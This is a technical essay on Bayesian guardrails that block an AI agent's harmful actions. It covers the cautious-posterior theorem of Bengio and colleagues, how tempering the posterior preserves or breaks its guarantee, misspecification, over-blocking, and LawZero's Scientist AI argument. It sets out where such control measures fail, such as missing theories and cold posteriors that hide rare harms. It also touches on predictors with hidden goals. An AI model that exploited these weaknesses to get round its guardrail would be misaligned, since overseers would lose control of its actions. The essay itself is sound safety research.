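Some safety proposals deliberately compute a posterior and use it to decide which actions an AI system may take, so they do not depend on what ordinary training produces. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such guardrail. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, cautiously estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Temperature controls how much weight the less likely theories keep, and one of them may be the theory that correctly predicts harm.

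### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bengio's team motivates the method with a committee of experts. Every member's theory fits the data equally well and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. The highest estimate on the committee can't be below the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail takes the highest estimate among those with enough posterior weight:

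1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives for the proposed action.
4. Block the action if this probability exceeds a threshold C.

Let π* be the prior probability of the true theory. By the theorem, if α is below δπ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the kept set at every time step. As long as it stays, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate. With π* = 1/2 and α = 0.01, the true theory has at most about a 2% chance of ever leaving the set. The theorem doesn't require independent data, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

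The proof tracks 1/w, where w is the posterior weight of the true theory. When the data come from that theory, 1/w does not rise on average. Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains through betting, bounds the probability that such a quantity ever gets large. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, never goes into debt and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K units. Similarly, 1/w starts at 1/π*, so it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/(δπ*). The true theory's weight therefore stays above δπ* with probability at least 1 − δ.

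The theorem assumes that the true theory belongs to a countable set of theories and has positive prior probability. It also assumes that someone can compute the posterior exactly and that every theory in the set gives a probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards followed one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. A very low α blocked almost every action, while an α near 1 blocked few and led to frequent explosions. Because the true rule had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00005. The intermediate values of α, which performed much like simple averaging, were probably too high for any guarantee.

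The bound also applies to only one action at a time. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have an independent 10% chance of causing an explosion, it has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### What temperature does to two theories

Suppose that two theories have equal priors and the data favour the first by 9 to 1. The first gives an action no chance of harm and the second gives it a 50% chance. Tempering changes the odds from 9 to 9^β:

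| β | T | Weight of the second theory | Averaged harm | Highest harm, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 37% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.015% | 0.008% | 0% |

If the priors and likelihoods are right, the second theory is true in a tenth of such cases, so the correct long-run rate of harm is 5%. The averaged estimate at β = 4 is about 650 times too low. The cautious estimate stays at 50% until cooling pushes the second theory's weight below α, then drops to zero.

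Warming can also lower the averaged estimate. If the data favoured the harmful theory by 9 to 1, the average would be 45% at β = 1 but 32% at β = 0.25, because warming moves both theories' weights back towards their priors.

The two forms of tempering agree in these examples because the priors are equal. They can differ greatly when the data can't distinguish two theories. Bengio's team considers one theory in which the harm variable records actual harm and another in which it records only reported harm. Both predict the same data until the reporting system fails, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the reporting theory, likelihood tempering keeps them at 10 to 1 at every temperature. Full tempering at β = 4 makes them 10,000 to 1, and the guardrail may then ignore the theory that includes unreported harm, even though there is no evidence against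 it.

Low temperatures may still be useful for search. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* suggests using low-temperature sampling to search for a plausible theory that predicts harm, which could make the search fast enough to check each action. The guarantee can still hold if the low temperature affects only the search and the guardrail uses the untempered weights to decide whether the theory is plausible.

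### Which temperatures keep the guarantee

The proof extends to warm posteriors. The extension below is a derivation, not a published result about harm bounds, although its main inequality is standard. Let Rᵢ be the likelihood of the data under theory i divided by their likelihood under the truth. With likelihood tempering, the truth's weight w satisfies

1/w = Σ (πᵢ/π*) Rᵢ^β

where πᵢ is the prior of theory i and the sum includes the truth itself, for which R = 1. When the data come from the truth, the average of Rᵢ is at most 1. For β between 0 and 1, raising to the power β is a concave operation, so

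E[Rᵢ^β] ≤ (E[Rᵢ])^β ≤ 1

*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) lists the same inequality among the basic properties of tempered likelihoods. The inequality also holds for each new observation given the earlier ones, so 1/w still does not rise on average. Ville's inequality therefore gives the same guarantee for a warm posterior as before, with the same α and δ.

Above β = 1 the inequality can fail. Suppose that the truth is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the alternative has mean 1 and the same variance. For one observation,

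E[R^β] = exp(β(β − 1)/2)

This is 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 2.72 at β = 2. After ten observations the values are 0.29 and about 22,000. The large value at β = 2 comes from rare samples, and on typical data the truth still gains weight. So the proof fails in this example, but the example doesn't show that the guardrail fails.

A lottery with 1,000 tickets gives an example of actual failure. The true theory gives every ticket an equal chance and has a prior probability of one half. The other half is spread evenly over 1,000 rival theories, each certain that a particular ticket will win. The draw rules out all but one of these rivals. The true theory's posterior weight is then 97% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 1 and 0.1% at β = 2. With α = 0.01, the posterior at β = 2 discards the true theory every time, although the theorem limits this risk to about 2% at β = 1. If the remaining rival agrees with the true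 theory about all later observations, more data will never correct the mistake.

Full tempering does better here, because it also squares the rivals' small priors and leaves the truth at 50%. In general, it raises each ordinary posterior weight to the power β and rescales the results to sum to one. For β above 1, the total before rescaling is at most one, so the truth's weight stays above (δπ*)^β whenever its ordinary weight stays above δπ*. A fully tempered cold posterior therefore has a guarantee, but only with a much smaller α. At β = 2, a developer would have to cut α from 0.01 to 0.0001 to keep the risk at 2%.

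As with the Cauchy prior, warm full tempering can fail because the tempered prior may have an infinite total. With infinitely many theories, this happens at β = 0.5 if the i-th theory's prior probability is proportional to 1/i².

Statisticians have long known that warm posteriors need fewer assumptions than the ordinary posterior to converge to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen cite 1991 consistency theorems by Barron and Cover that hold for any β below 1 but need extra conditions at β = 1. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a similar result by Walker and Hjort. Bhattacharya and colleagues discuss a case where the ordinary posterior settles far from the truth while every warm posterior converges to it.

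These results could help with theories that have continuous parameters, where any exact setting usually has zero prior probability and the harm theorem does not apply. The theorem from Bhattacharya's team requires only enough prior probability near the truth, and it shows that the posterior concentrates on theories that predict the data almost as the truth does. But two such theories can still disagree about the harm from an action nobody has tried, so the theorem does not bound harm by itself.

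### When the true theory is missing

Changing the temperature reweights the theories under consideration but can't add a new theory. If a dangerous action has zero probability of harm under every theory, the average and maximum of those probabilities are zero at every temperature.

Warming can repair part of the argument when the error is milder. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* considers theories that assume a variance of 1 when the data have a variance of 2. Suppose that the data have mean 0 and variance v, and compare the theory with mean 1 to the theory with mean 0, both with an assumed variance of 1. The average of R^β for one observation is now

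exp(β²v/2 − β/2)

which is at most 1 only if β ≤ 1/v. With v = 2, the ordinary posterior fails this test and any β up to 0.5 passes it. This fits the finding in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) that some misspecified problems need a β well below 1.

The repair protects only the best available theory, which may still give the wrong probability of harm. Suppose harm occurs when an outcome exceeds 3. The true probability of harm in this example is 1.7%, but it is 0.13% under the theory with mean 0 and variance 1. With enough data, that theory has nearly all the posterior weight at any fixed temperature, so the guardrail's estimate is about 13 times too low.

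The same formula allows cold posteriors when the data are less noisy than the theories assume. With v = 0.1, it allows any β up to 10. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) likewise gives a misspecified example in which a β above 1 performs best. Misspecification can therefore call for either warming or cooling, as it can for prediction. SafeBayes can choose a warm temperature from data, but it is designed to predict well and does not check whether theories that predict harm keep enough weight.

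The posterior may not converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories under which the coin is biased by the same amount in opposite directions. The posterior switches infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. Tempering with β < 1 multiplies the log odds by β, which makes their swings smaller at any given time, but the swings still grow without limit.

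*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, argues that the bound has no fallback if the true theory is missing, and that checking whether the theory is present amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. Bengio's team notes that with independent data the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The first criticism is still right about harm, because those theories can underestimate it, as the Gaussian example shows.

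The second criticism is slightly too strong. The guardrail would still work with a theory that is wrong about some things, as long as the theory predicts the observations as well as the truth does and never understates harm. This condition is easier to meet, but nobody has a general way to check it either.

### The cost of warming

A warm posterior keeps the guarantee but blocks more actions. Under full tempering, or with equal priors, warming can never remove a theory from the kept set. To see why, let wᵢ be a theory's ordinary posterior weight. The share that the guardrail compares with α is

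1 / Σ (wⱼ/wᵢ)^β

where the sum runs over the theory itself and every theory ranked above it. Each ratio is at least 1, so lowering β lowers the sum and raises the share. The kept set can only grow, and so can the highest estimate of harm.

The increase can be large. Suppose 101 theories have equal priors. At β = 1, one has 90% of the posterior and predicts no harm from any of 100 possible actions. The other 100 have 0.1% each, and each predicts certain harm from a different action. With α = 0.01, the guardrail blocks nothing at β = 1 but blocks 70 of the 100 actions at β = 0.5. Neither setting has a 95% guarantee, because the true theory has a prior of 1/101 and the guarantee therefore needs α below about 0.0005. With α that small, the guardrail blocks all 100 actions even at β = 1.

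A developer might still want to warm the posterior to protect against misspecification. Suppose a theory with the right estimate of harm fits the data slightly worse than its only rival, by 0.01 in log loss per observation. With equal priors and α = 0.01, the theory with the right estimate stays in the kept set only while nβ is below about 460. With a million observations, that requires a temperature of about 2,200, comparable to the very warm settings used to measure complexity and influence. With an effective sample size that small, the posterior would also keep many false theories that predict harm. Developers can't use this calculation to choose a safe temperature, because nobody knows the gap in fit beforehand.

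Bengio's team lists excessive caution as an open problem. One suggestion is to let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which could rule out some false alarms without cooling the posterior.

### LawZero's later safety argument

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system that could serve as such a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a network trained to approximate a posterior over natural-language statements. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards the network for the real-world effects of its predictions.

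This guardrail averages over theories instead of taking the highest estimate. It calculates how much releasing an answer would increase the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the release if the increase reaches a threshold. In the two-theory example, suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer, and that releasing it raises this to 50% under the second theory but leaves it unchanged under the first. The increase in log-odds is 5.4 at β = 0.25, 4.0 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 4. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the answer at β = 0.25 and β = 1 but allow it at β = 4.

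Averaging avoids much of the excessive caution, which would be severe here because the paper allows any theory that can be written as a program, with a prior that favours short ones. If the true theory took 1,000 bits to write, its prior might be about 2^(−1000), and the earlier theorem would need α below 10^(−301). But an average can be far below the true risk. It implies only that the true probability of harm is at most the average divided by the true theory's posterior weight.

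The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of a different risk, that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss when training begins, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which training does not reward. In one example, a predictor must make 10,000 specific errors, each with a probability of 1%, so the probability of making them all would be 10^(−20,000) if they were independent. The theorem does not assume independence, and nobody has measured either factor for a real system.

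A cold posterior would weaken this argument. The paper uses the probability of harm under the posterior to judge whether a predictor is dangerous. If developers trained towards a cold posterior and also used it to judge danger, the theorem could count a system as safe because the training target and the safety test ignored the same unlikely theories. The errors would also be coordinated without any hidden goal, since one temperature would lower the estimate of harm wherever only an unlikely theory predicted it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

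More computing power would not correct underestimates of harm that come from a cold posterior. Bengio argues that such guardrails could become safer as computing power grows, because their estimates would approach the true posterior. But if a network is trained towards a cold posterior, its estimates would approach that posterior instead.
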